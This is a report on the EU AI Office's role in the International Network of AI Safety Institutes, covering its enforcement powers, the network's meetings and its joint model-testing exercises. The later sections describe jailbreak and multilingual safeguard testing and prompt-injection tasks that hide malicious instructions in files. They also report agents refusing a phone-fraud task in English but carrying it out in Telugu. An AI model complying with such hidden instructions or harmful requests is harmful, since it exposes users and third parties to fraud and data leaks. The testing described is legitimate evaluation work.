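# The European Union's membership in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

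## What are the network and the EU AI Office?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that study and test advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Nine countries and the European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union (EU), launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In December 2025 the members changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. "The network" here means the group under either name.

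The Commission takes part through its AI Office, which oversees the developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. A typical member of the network is a research body that tests a company's models with the company's agreement. The AI Office can test models, but it can also demand documents from the company, order it to correct a fault and fine it.

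### Testing a model and regulating its developer

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, usually without power to make or enforce rules. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three belong to the government, rely on technical staff, concentrate on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. The UK institute was much larger, with around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

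The institutes mainly evaluate models by giving them a range of tasks and recording what they do. The UK institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), began by asking whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, supply expert knowledge of chemistry or biology that also has harmful uses, or take a series of actions on its own that people would find hard to control. It also asked whether users could get around a model's safeguards and draw out harmful answers. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. If elicitation is poor, a test can miss a dangerous ability. Two institutes that test the same model in different ways may therefore disagree about it, which gives them a practical reason to compare methods.

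An institute that finds something alarming can tell the developer, brief its ministers or publish the finding. It cannot make the developer act, and it needs the developer's consent to test a model before release. Araujo and colleagues think that government status has probably helped institutes negotiate this access, because a company that refuses risks stricter rules later. This gives institutes some leverage, but it depends on laws that a government might pass rather than on laws the institutes can apply themselves.

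Under regulation, legislators set out what a developer must do, and an authority checks whether the developer has done it. The authority may run the same tests as an institute but use the results differently. If a test measures how well a model writes malicious code, an institute would put the result in a research paper, while a regulator can use it to help show that a company has neglected a legal duty, and can then order a remedy. Companies therefore have reason to be more careful about what they give a regulator.

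Araujo and colleagues argue that the first institutes benefited from having no regulatory power, because they avoided a good deal of procedure and stayed out of political disputes over an economically important industry. This let them stay small and move quickly. The argument is plausible, but it is based on three institutes that were about a year old or younger, none of which had ever had regulatory power.

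### The network's mission statement

The founding document is a short mission statement by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its signatories are the "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The term "government mandated offices" was needed because several members had no institute at the launch. South Korea opened its institute days later, France in early 2025 and Australia later still. The term also covers the AI Office, which has never called itself an institute.

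Members agreed on four priorities:

- **Research:** to advance the study of the risks and capabilities of advanced AI together with the wider scientific community, and to share the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** to work towards common best practices for testing advanced systems. This may include joint testing exercises, in which several members test the same models together, and the exchange of results from tests at home.
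- **Guidance:** to develop shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test result.
- **Inclusion:** to bring in countries and partners from all regions and at all levels of development, by sharing information and technical tools in a form that they can use.

Members committed to very little. They "plan" to pursue the four priorities "in line with our mandates", so no member has to do anything its own government has not authorised, and each priority is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members describe the network as a "forum" for technical expertise. It is not a treaty organisation. The statement provides for no votes, budget, secretariat or means of settling disputes, and nothing that members agree in the network binds a government or a company. The network builds on a statement of intent from the AI summit in Seoul six months earlier.

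The reference to mandates matters most for the Commission, because the AI Office's mandate includes enforcing the AI Act against companies whose models the network's members test. Every other founding member could read the reference as a reminder to stay within a research role. On a plain reading, the AI Office can join the network and keep its enforcement role, while the other members don't have to help with enforcement. The wording doesn't settle what happens when the same information is useful for both research and enforcement.

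Members also describe themselves collectively as "technical organisations" that help governments understand risks and "suggest solutions". This description is fair for most of the ten, but it fits only about one of the AI Office's six units.

### The AI Office

The Commission established the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 and placed it inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), its department for digital policy (Munch, 2024, *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*). The AI Act's definitions, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, describe the "AI Office" as the Commission's function of contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision of AI systems and models. The office is therefore part of the Commission, not a separate agency, and any fine it issues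 comes from the Commission. Commission officials represent the EU at the network's meetings, and their superiors also handle trade, industrial policy and relations with Washington.

The AI Office is Directorate A of DG CONNECT. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units: robotics and AI research, regulation and compliance, AI safety, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life sciences. The office also has two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs. Much of its work has nothing to do with testing dangerous capabilities. It can penalise developers, but it also promotes AI start-ups and the use of AI in European industry.

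The AI Safety unit (internal code A.3) comes closest to being an AI safety institute. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported in December 2025 that the post of head of unit had been vacant since the AI Office started work in June 2024. The EU therefore had no counterpart to the directors of the other institutes during the network's first year. The office also lacked a lead scientific adviser then, but by August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford.

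The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, the date of the latest exact figures, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that had pressed the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. Her figure is close to the size of the regulation unit alone and may leave out safety staff who also work on cases. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to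 the EU's 2027 budget.

#### What it enforces

The AI Act covers many uses of AI, and the AI Office shares its enforcement with national authorities, which supervise most individual AI systems. Araujo and colleagues therefore overstated the Office's role when they wrote in 2024 that it regulates the whole AI market in the EU. The Office is in charge of the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that these rules apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU, such as those in California.

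All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Further duties apply to providers of the most advanced models, which may cause large-scale harm that the AI Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Safety institutes test for many of these risks.

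Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. According to Soares, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign still has these duties and must show the AI Office in some other way that it meets them.

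The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Virkkunen had told Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory at that point. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

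#### One office, two tasks

The AI Office develops methods for evaluating models and also enforces the law on the companies that make them. Other regulators divide such work between a laboratory and a legal department, but the division between the AI Office's safety and regulation units is much less clear. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a July call for applicants from the European Commission, describes a "technology specialist" whom either unit might hire. This person may build benchmarks for the capabilities and systemic risks of general-purpose models, and run the evaluations. They may also join a case team that detects and investigates breaches of the AI Act, and may deal with companies and with countries outside the EU.

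A job advertisement is weak evidence of how staff spend their days. Still, the Commission placed the whole call under the heading of its "enforcement team", and expects to offer about 40 such contracts in 2027 if funding allows. It plainly does not intend to separate its evaluators from its investigators. It has good reasons for this, because people who understand how a model behaves are scarce, and without them investigators would have to take the developer's word for most things. But when a foreign institute discusses a test with an AI Office specialist, that specialist may later work on a case against the developer.

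### The ten members and their powers

The table lists the body that represents each member and whether that body can itself compel a developer to hand over information, give access to a model or change the model. It omits the powers of other parts of the same government, except where the difference is important.

| Member | Representative body | Parent ministry or agency | Can the body compel developers (December 2026)? |
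|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | No power known |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | No power known |
| European Commission | AI Office | DG CONNECT | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprise | No power known |
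| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | No |
| Kenya | Kenya AI Safety Institute | Unconfirmed | No power known |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute (Digital Trust Centre) | Nanyang Technological University, with the Infocomm Media Development Authority | No power known |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the Ministry of Science and ICT | No, but the ministry can |
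| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Department of Commerce | No |

Some answers are less certain than others. Those for Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States are based on what Araujo and colleagues found in October 2024. "No power known" marks bodies that governments set up for research, testing or advice, though a law passed during 2026 could have changed their mandates.

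South Korea is the closest comparison to the EU. Its AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026 and contains safety duties for the most powerful AI systems. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate companies, order them to stop or correct a breach, and fine those that disobey. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose any for at least a year. The Act tasks the Korea AI Safety Institute with researching risks, evaluation methods and standards, and with cooperating with other countries. Developers that talk to the institute are therefore dealing with researchers, but ones who work under the ministry that enforces the law.

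France's position in the network is unusual. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply there, as in every EU country, but the AI Office enforces them. The French institute therefore takes part only as a testing body, alongside the regulator that supervises France's leading developer, Mistral AI.

The AI Office is the only one of the ten member bodies that clearly has enforcement powers of its own. At least one other member government, South Korea's, also has such powers, and it differs from the EU mainly in where it puts its enforcers. South Korea's work in the ministry, one step away from the institute, while the EU's work in the same directorate as its evaluators and partly do the same jobs. The EU's penalties are also much larger. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is serious for any developer, unlike South Korea's 30 million won.

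The exception is also recent, because for a little over twenty months after the network's launch in San Francisco, the AI Office was a member but could not fine model providers or order them to do anything. All three joint testing exercises that the members have published date from that period, the last from July 2025, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). In those exercises, the other institutes worked with an office whose powers had not yet begun but had a known starting date. If its presence made anyone cautious, they were reacting to the powers it would later have.

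## How did the Commission join, and what part has it had in the meetings?

The EU joined the network in stages between May and November 2024. It signed a statement of intent at the AI summit in Seoul, opened a technical dialogue with the US institute, appeared on a US list of members, and then adopted the mission statement in San Francisco. Members had arranged six meetings by December 2026, but published accounts describe a specific contribution by the AI Office at only two, those in San Francisco and Vancouver.

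### The Seoul Statement

The EU and ten countries agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* on 21 May 2024, declaring a "shared ambition" to develop an international network "among key partners" (UK government, 2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

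They had in mind broader joint work than the network later took on. They might share information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks, and monitor harms and safety incidents. Incident monitoring was not among the four priorities in the mission statement six months later. The Commission has since sought such information on its own from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The UK government's press release *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* presented the agreement as a commitment to launch the network. The statement itself is weaker. It lists steps that signatories "may" take, and asks them to align their policies only "where appropriate" and in line with their own "governance frameworks". This left the EU free to sign while it completed the AI Act, which came into force that August.

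The planned network was for institutions, so the EU had to choose one to represent it. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that the EU had suggested the AI Office would serve as its AI safety institute. *The Paris Summit*, from the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, says instead that the EU announced this. The AI Office already existed in law but did not start work until the following month.

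### The dialogue with Washington and the list of members

The United States had already set up a dialogue with the AI Office in April 2024 to develop tools for evaluating AI models, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The dialogue was part of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers. Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CONNECT, and Laurie Locascio, the US under secretary of commerce for standards and technology, launched it at the Department of Commerce in Washington on 11 July. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, and Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US institute, led the technical discussion.

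NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists the day's three main topics as watermarking and authenticating AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for societal good, which in practice meant weather modelling. Model evaluation was not among them. The experts came from bodies including the US Department of Energy and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. This agenda suited the AI Office, which has a unit for societal good, better than it suited an institute set up to test advanced models. The meeting mattered more for diplomacy than for testing, because the two sides treated each other as counterparts and repeated the ambition from Seoul. Viola said that their cooperation "paves the way" for an international network.

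The United States named the members in September, when it announced the San Francisco meeting. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) lists the EU and nine countries. The list includes Kenya, which had not signed the Seoul Statement, but omits Germany and Italy, which had. CSIS describes the two European countries as potential members until then, and says Kenya took the last place "at this stage". The United States gave no reason for the change in its announcement.

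The omission made the Commission's seat more important within the EU, because France is the only member state with its own seat. The other twenty-six, including Germany and Italy, can take part in the network only through the Commission.

### How the AI Office qualified

The wording on who could belong changed during 2024. The Seoul Statement referred to "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes". In September the Department of Commerce expected experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". By November the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes referred to "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation".

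The September wording did not fit the AI Office well, because the Office does some scientific work but is part of the Commission and has a law to apply. The November wording drops "scientific" and requires only that an office have a mandate from its government and some role in AI safety and evaluation. The AI Office has both, and the wording does not exclude bodies that also enforce rules. The drafters may not have had the EU in mind, though, since other members also lacked an institute at the launch.

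Within the EU, the office's authority to take part comes from the legal act that created it, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Four passages are relevant:

- **Recital 5**, part of the preamble, says that the new structure should "have a global vocation".
- **Article 2(2)(a)** has the office contribute to a coherent EU approach to international initiatives on AI, in coordination with the member states and in line with EU positions.
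- **Article 3(1)(a)** has it develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose AI models.
- **Article 7** has it contribute to the Commission's cooperation with non-EU countries and international organisations, including cooperation on AI regulation and governance.

These provisions are broad enough to cover a forum on testing methods, although the Commission adopted them four months before the Seoul summit and they don't mention safety institutes or joint tests. They limit the office to contributing to cooperation "by the Commission", so it does not conduct a foreign policy of its own. This is consistent with the mission statement, which names the European Commission, not the AI Office, as the member. The decision doesn't explain how the office should coordinate with the member states before it takes a position.

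Article 7 also instructs the office to promote "the Union approach to trustworthy AI", so its officials do not attend simply as neutral scientists. US CAISI similarly takes part to further practices that "reflect American values", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Unlike the American approach, the EU's includes a binding law.

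### The six meetings

The table shows who hosted or led each meeting and what the EU is known to have done. "None named" means that published accounts identify no EU representative, though someone from the Commission may have attended.

| Meeting | Host or leader | EU representative | Known EU contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | US Departments of Commerce and State; US institute as chair | Lucilla Sioli, billed for an EU side event | Coordinated a statement on risk assessment with the UK |
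| Paris, February 2025 | France hosted the surrounding AI Action Summit | None named | None specified |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Canada | Lucilla Sioli | Helped to run the cybersecurity tests published there |
| San Diego, December 2025 | US CAISI, by its own account | None named | None specified |
| India, February 2026 | India hosted the surrounding AI Impact Summit; UK as coordinator | None named | None specified |
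| Seoul, July 2026 | Host not named; UK as coordinator | None named | None specified |

#### San Francisco, November 2024

The network launched at a two-day working meeting on 20 and 21 November. AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the network attended alongside the members. The US institute became the first chair, and members still had to discuss the network's governance and how often it would meet, according to NIST's *FACT SHEET*.

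The meeting covered AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. The AI Office was most prominent in risk assessment. The European Commission reported in *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), published as the meeting opened, that its AI Office had coordinated the joint statement on risk assessment with the UK. American, British and Singaporean experts led the pilot joint test.

Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. NIST names the United States, Australia and South Korea among the donors, along with the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists support. The EU is not on the list, though it may have paid for similar research through its own programmes. In describing the subject, the Commission included "regulatory" measures among the approaches that should complement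 technical ones, while the guidance the US institute released for the occasion set out voluntary approaches.

The EU also used the trip to talk about its rules. *Brussels to the Bay*, an invitation from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), advertised a lunchtime discussion in San Francisco with Sioli, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code of Practice. The programme covered the outcomes of the network's meeting and progress on the code.

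Europeans and others also raised regulation at the main meeting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, clearly supported making tests of advanced AI mandatory, TIME reported. The Commission was more general in its public comment, saying that the launch began a new phase of international collaboration on AI safety, according to ANSA's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes its debut* (2024). This is close to the wording of the mission statement.

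#### Paris, February 2025

Members met for the second time around the AI Action Summit in Paris (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). They published the results of another joint test and an inventory of risk assessment tools, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the Canadian minister.

By then people were openly doubting that the network would last. Donald Trump had returned to office, and even in November it had been unclear what his election would mean for the US institute, which chaired the network. Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of the South Korean institute, was calmer in an interview with the regulatory news service MLex (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says*). Kim expected the uncertainty to last a few more months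 but said that all the planned events in Paris had gone ahead and that members had agreed to meet next in Vancouver.

None of these accounts identifies the Commission's representative in Paris or describes what that person did. The city's location in the EU doesn't show what part the Commission had, because France, not the Commission, hosted the summit.

#### Vancouver, July 2025

The Vancouver meeting is the best evidence that the EU is an active member. It began on 14 July, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and was the first since the British and American institutes removed "safety" from their names (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) published a photograph of nine representatives, including Sioli, in its notice of the meeting. The notice lists every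 member except Kenya as present.

The meeting was for directors, but the AI Office's safety unit had no head at the time, so the EU sent Sioli, who was in charge of the entire office. The directors of research institutes were therefore dealing with the official responsible for both the EU's evaluators and its future enforcers.

The Commission publicised its role more than it had since the launch. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office as "actively participating" and as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The EU did this technical work under the UK, which led the cybersecurity part of the exercise. Singapore led the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Australia and Canada led a research agenda on AI-generated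 content that appeared at the same time.

Members also made decisions in Vancouver about the network's priorities, governance and collaborations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, but its briefing doesn't include the details. Kim later added that the UK would take over the leadership from the United States after November, and that a proposal to rename the network had failed because some members opposed it (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*).

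Nothing public indicates whether the Commission was among the opponents. It had a plausible motive, since it was about to apply a law that requires companies to manage large-scale risks, and a network with "safety" in its title supported that aim. But other members could have had their own reasons to object, and the Commission's motive doesn't show that it did.

### The new name and the British coordinator

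The opposition had ended by December 2025, when members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They adopted the network's present name, which leaves out "safety", and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced both changes on 9 December.

It says the new focus reflects "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". Kim similarly said that the network had to realign its priorities with rapid changes in AI since its launch. The same report, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025), adds that the UK had led the calls for a new name. Neither explanation accounts for why the members who objected in July agreed five months later. In October, Kim had said that the institutes were turning from hypothetical threats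 posed by the underlying models to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*).

The network's stated purpose changed along with its name. In 2024, members wanted a common technical understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". The British announcement describes a network that builds shared approaches to "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI". This description omits mitigations, the measures that reduce a risk. The announcement does not mention the 2024 mission statement, so it is unclear whether the old priorities still formally apply.

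This was a small change for most members, because they already spent much of their time together on evaluation methods. It mattered more to the AI Office, which has to judge under the AI Act whether a model's abilities create a systemic risk and whether the developer has dealt with that risk properly. A reliable measurement helps with the first judgement but isn't enough to settle either.

The talks in San Diego touched on this gap. One open question was whether evaluations should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm in the real world. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports the argument that tests would then address concrete scenarios rather than abstract abilities. Participants also pointed out that many evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks, don't measure risk. An office that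 has to connect a score to a legal duty needs an answer to the question about risk models, though a laboratory can continue to publish scores without one.

The Commission does not appear to have published a statement on the new name or on the UK's appointment. It published its own articles on the San Francisco and Vancouver meetings, but apparently none on San Diego. The British announcement quotes only the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and the interim director of UK AISI, Adam Beaumont. It is unclear whether the Commission supported the change, accepted it reluctantly or thought it not worth an article.

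Kim expected the UK to co-host the meeting, but NIST states that US CAISI hosted it. NIST's notice also mistakenly counts the European Union as one of the "ten countries" whose bodies make up the network, though in practice the EU has one seat like every other member.

#### What the coordinator does

The UK has the title of coordinator rather than chair, the title the United States had held. No published description gives the coordinator authority over other members. The announcement mentions only "helping shape efforts" towards rigorous measurement.

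The coordinator does a good deal of drafting. The UK AI Security Institute committed to turning the San Diego discussions into more detailed guidance during 2026. It described itself as coordinator "in 2026", which suggests a one-year term, although neither British text includes an end date or the name of the next coordinator.

The coordinator also affects what outsiders can know about the EU. Since San Diego, most of the detailed public accounts have come from London, with some from Washington and Seoul. These accounts give prominence to those governments' own institutes, and might not mention an AI Office official even if one had spoken at length. The thin record after Vancouver is therefore weak evidence that the EU became less active, and better evidence that the Commission stopped publicising its participation.

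### India and Seoul, 2026

The next meeting was due to take place in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit hosted by India, which is not a member of the network. The UK AI Security Institute said beforehand that members planned to compare lessons, try out their approaches on real uses of AI and agree priorities for the next phase. NIST also mentioned discussions at the summit. Both notices were written before the summit, so they don't establish who attended or what they agreed, and the EU's part in these discussions is unknown.

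Members met in Seoul in July, again alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. They talked with companies and civil society groups about evaluation tools and the difficulties of testing AI agents. The network completed its first guidance on best practice at the same time. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the EU as a member but names no EU speaker.

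The same account links to three articles in which member institutes discuss questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems and not just the models inside them. The Canadian institute discussed which details evaluators should publish and which they should withhold, and the French institute discussed how to set priorities when time and money are short. The AI Office wrote none of these articles, though it might have had something distinctive to add, especially on the Canadian topic, since companies must give it information by law. The account also doesn't mention Matthieu Delescluse, by then the EU's head of AI safety, whose appointment had become public in December 2025.

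The Commission is not known to have hosted any of the six meetings or held an office in the network. The network's two leaders so far, the United States and the United Kingdom, have both taken part through institutes without regulatory powers. The EU came closest to a leading role in 2024, when it shared responsibility with the UK for the risk assessment statement.

Members planned to agree on further best practices after Seoul, especially for AI agents. No later meeting had become public by early December 2026. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers shortly after Seoul, so every known meeting took place before it had them.

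## What did the AI Office do in the joint tests?

The AI Office ran models in only one of the network's three joint testing exercises, the one on AI agents that members published in July 2025. It worked with the UK and Australia on that exercise's cybersecurity tests. It has no recorded role in the first exercise, and its only traceable work in the second was some help with analysis.

| Exercise | What members tested | Leaders | Recorded part of the AI Office |
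|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | One model on mathematics, reading and multilingual questions | US, UK, Singapore | None |
| Second, February 2025 | Two models on harmful requests in ten languages, and one of them on cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, UK | Input and analysis on cybersecurity |
| Third, July 2025 | Agents on fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and on cybersecurity | Singapore, UK | Ran cybersecurity tests and analysed the records |

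### The pilot, November 2024

The United States, the UK and Singapore wanted to find out what happens when three institutes test the same model. In October and November 2024 they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes unanswerable questions to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU covers fourteen languages, and only the US institute ran it. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but they were studying the testing procedure.

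On mathematics, Singapore's team first got a score of 89.9%, while the American team got 96.4% and the British team 94.8%, although all three had used similar prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams then shared their code and the model's answers and reviewed them together. The gap came from the limit on how much text the model could write and the way each team's program extracted the final answer. A model that solves a problem correctly can still score zero if the limit cuts it off too early or the program misses the answer. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

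The reading test produced a wider gap, this time because the teams had prompted the model differently, not because anyone had made a mistake. On a scale of 0 to 100, the UK's team got 73.3 with basic instructions and no worked examples. Singapore's team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked the model to reason before answering, spent extra time improving the instructions, and got 82.7. The teams discussed registering their methods before a test and reporting a range of scores instead of one.

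Other members gave "input" and discussed the early findings, but the network named only the three leaders. So when Adan and colleagues coded every member's role in the three exercises, they found no record of what the AI Office did. Its staff may have joined the discussions, but they didn't run the model.

### Ten languages, February 2025

Members next tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore led this work with Japan. According to *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations of 699 English prompts, in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

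Singapore's institute ran the prompts on Google's Gemma 2 and on Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI. A third model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

The safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but in every language they stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. They worked best against requests to violate intellectual property and worst against jailbreaking. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, responses sometimes contained a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions.

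The human checks were necessary. The grading model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, according to Adan and colleagues. An institute that relied on automated grades would have made more errors in some languages than in others. The human reviewers weren't fully reliable either, since some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The results come from a single run in each language.

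The UK led a smaller part of the exercise, on cybersecurity. Its institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and on a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. It ran each task ten times in each language and each French prompt ten times, for a total of 800 runs on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The teams used one testing framework from the start, which saved the time they had spent reconciling their methods in the pilot.

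#### Looking for the EU's part

Vij and colleagues name the European Union as a participant, but their list of 46 contributors appears to include nobody from the AI Office. The list gives no affiliations, but Adan and colleagues used its order to estimate each member's share. The lead institute comes first, and most of the other members follow alphabetically. The EU's contributors should come between Canada's and France's, but nobody is listed there.

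The EU did not take charge of a language either. French and English were the only official EU languages in the exercise, and the French institute handled French. The AI Office therefore had less to offer than the institutes in Japan or Kenya, whose staff could check answers in a language that few of the others knew.

The AI Office's only visible contribution appears in a short paper that members published for the Paris summit. The paper (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) lists the European Commission with Australia, the United States and Singapore among the members that gave "input and analysis" on the cybersecurity tests, but it doesn't explain what the Commission's input was. Adan and colleagues rate the evidence for the AI Office's role as low, and caution that such documents may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. The office probably followed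 the exercise and commented on results that the UK had produced.

### AI agents, July 2025

Nine of the ten members took part in the third exercise, the network's largest. The United States did not, though the others used a version of Cybench that US CAISI had built. They tested AI agents, which are harder to evaluate than chatbots because a reviewer has to judge a series of actions as well as text. An agent can take dozens of actions through tools such as email or a command line before it finishes, and any of them may be harmful, mistaken or the result of a fault in the test.

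#### Fraud and data leaks

Singapore's institute led half of the exercise, giving two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools to prevent real harm. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user openly asked for something criminal. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read for a harmless job. The rest were harmless but easy to do carelessly, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contained a password.

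The agent built on Model A behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the one built on Model B in about 23%. Both rates were much lower than in the previous exercise, although that exercise used different models and tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to pose as a phone company and send a customer a fake link for changing a PIN. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu.

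A safe result could also be misleading. The Canadian analysts found that hidden instructions were less likely to work in Farsi than in English, but they doubted that the agents were more cautious in Farsi. The agents often failed to use the translated tools at all, so they couldn't complete the harmful action. The analysts expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

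None of the work in the joint tests can be traced to the AI Office. In its summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* credits Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea with specific tasks under Singapore's lead, such as translating, checking grades or writing new tests.

#### The cybersecurity tests

The AI Office's documented work was in the other half. Seah and colleagues confirm the Commission's account of this and name UK AISI and Australia as the other two members that ran the tests. The teams used two open-source models, which they called Model E and Model F.

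They gave the agents two sets of "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent has to find hidden text by breaking a code or exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 easier ones. Each agent worked inside an isolated computer environment, where it could run commands and write short programs.

All three teams began with the same settings to make sure their systems matched. Each agent had ten attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Each team then changed different settings while keeping the others fixed. They varied the agent's instructions, the tools it could use, the token limit and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Finally, analysts from several institutes divided up the results and the transcripts, which record each step an agent took. UK AISI lists the AI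 Office among the members that analysed transcripts.

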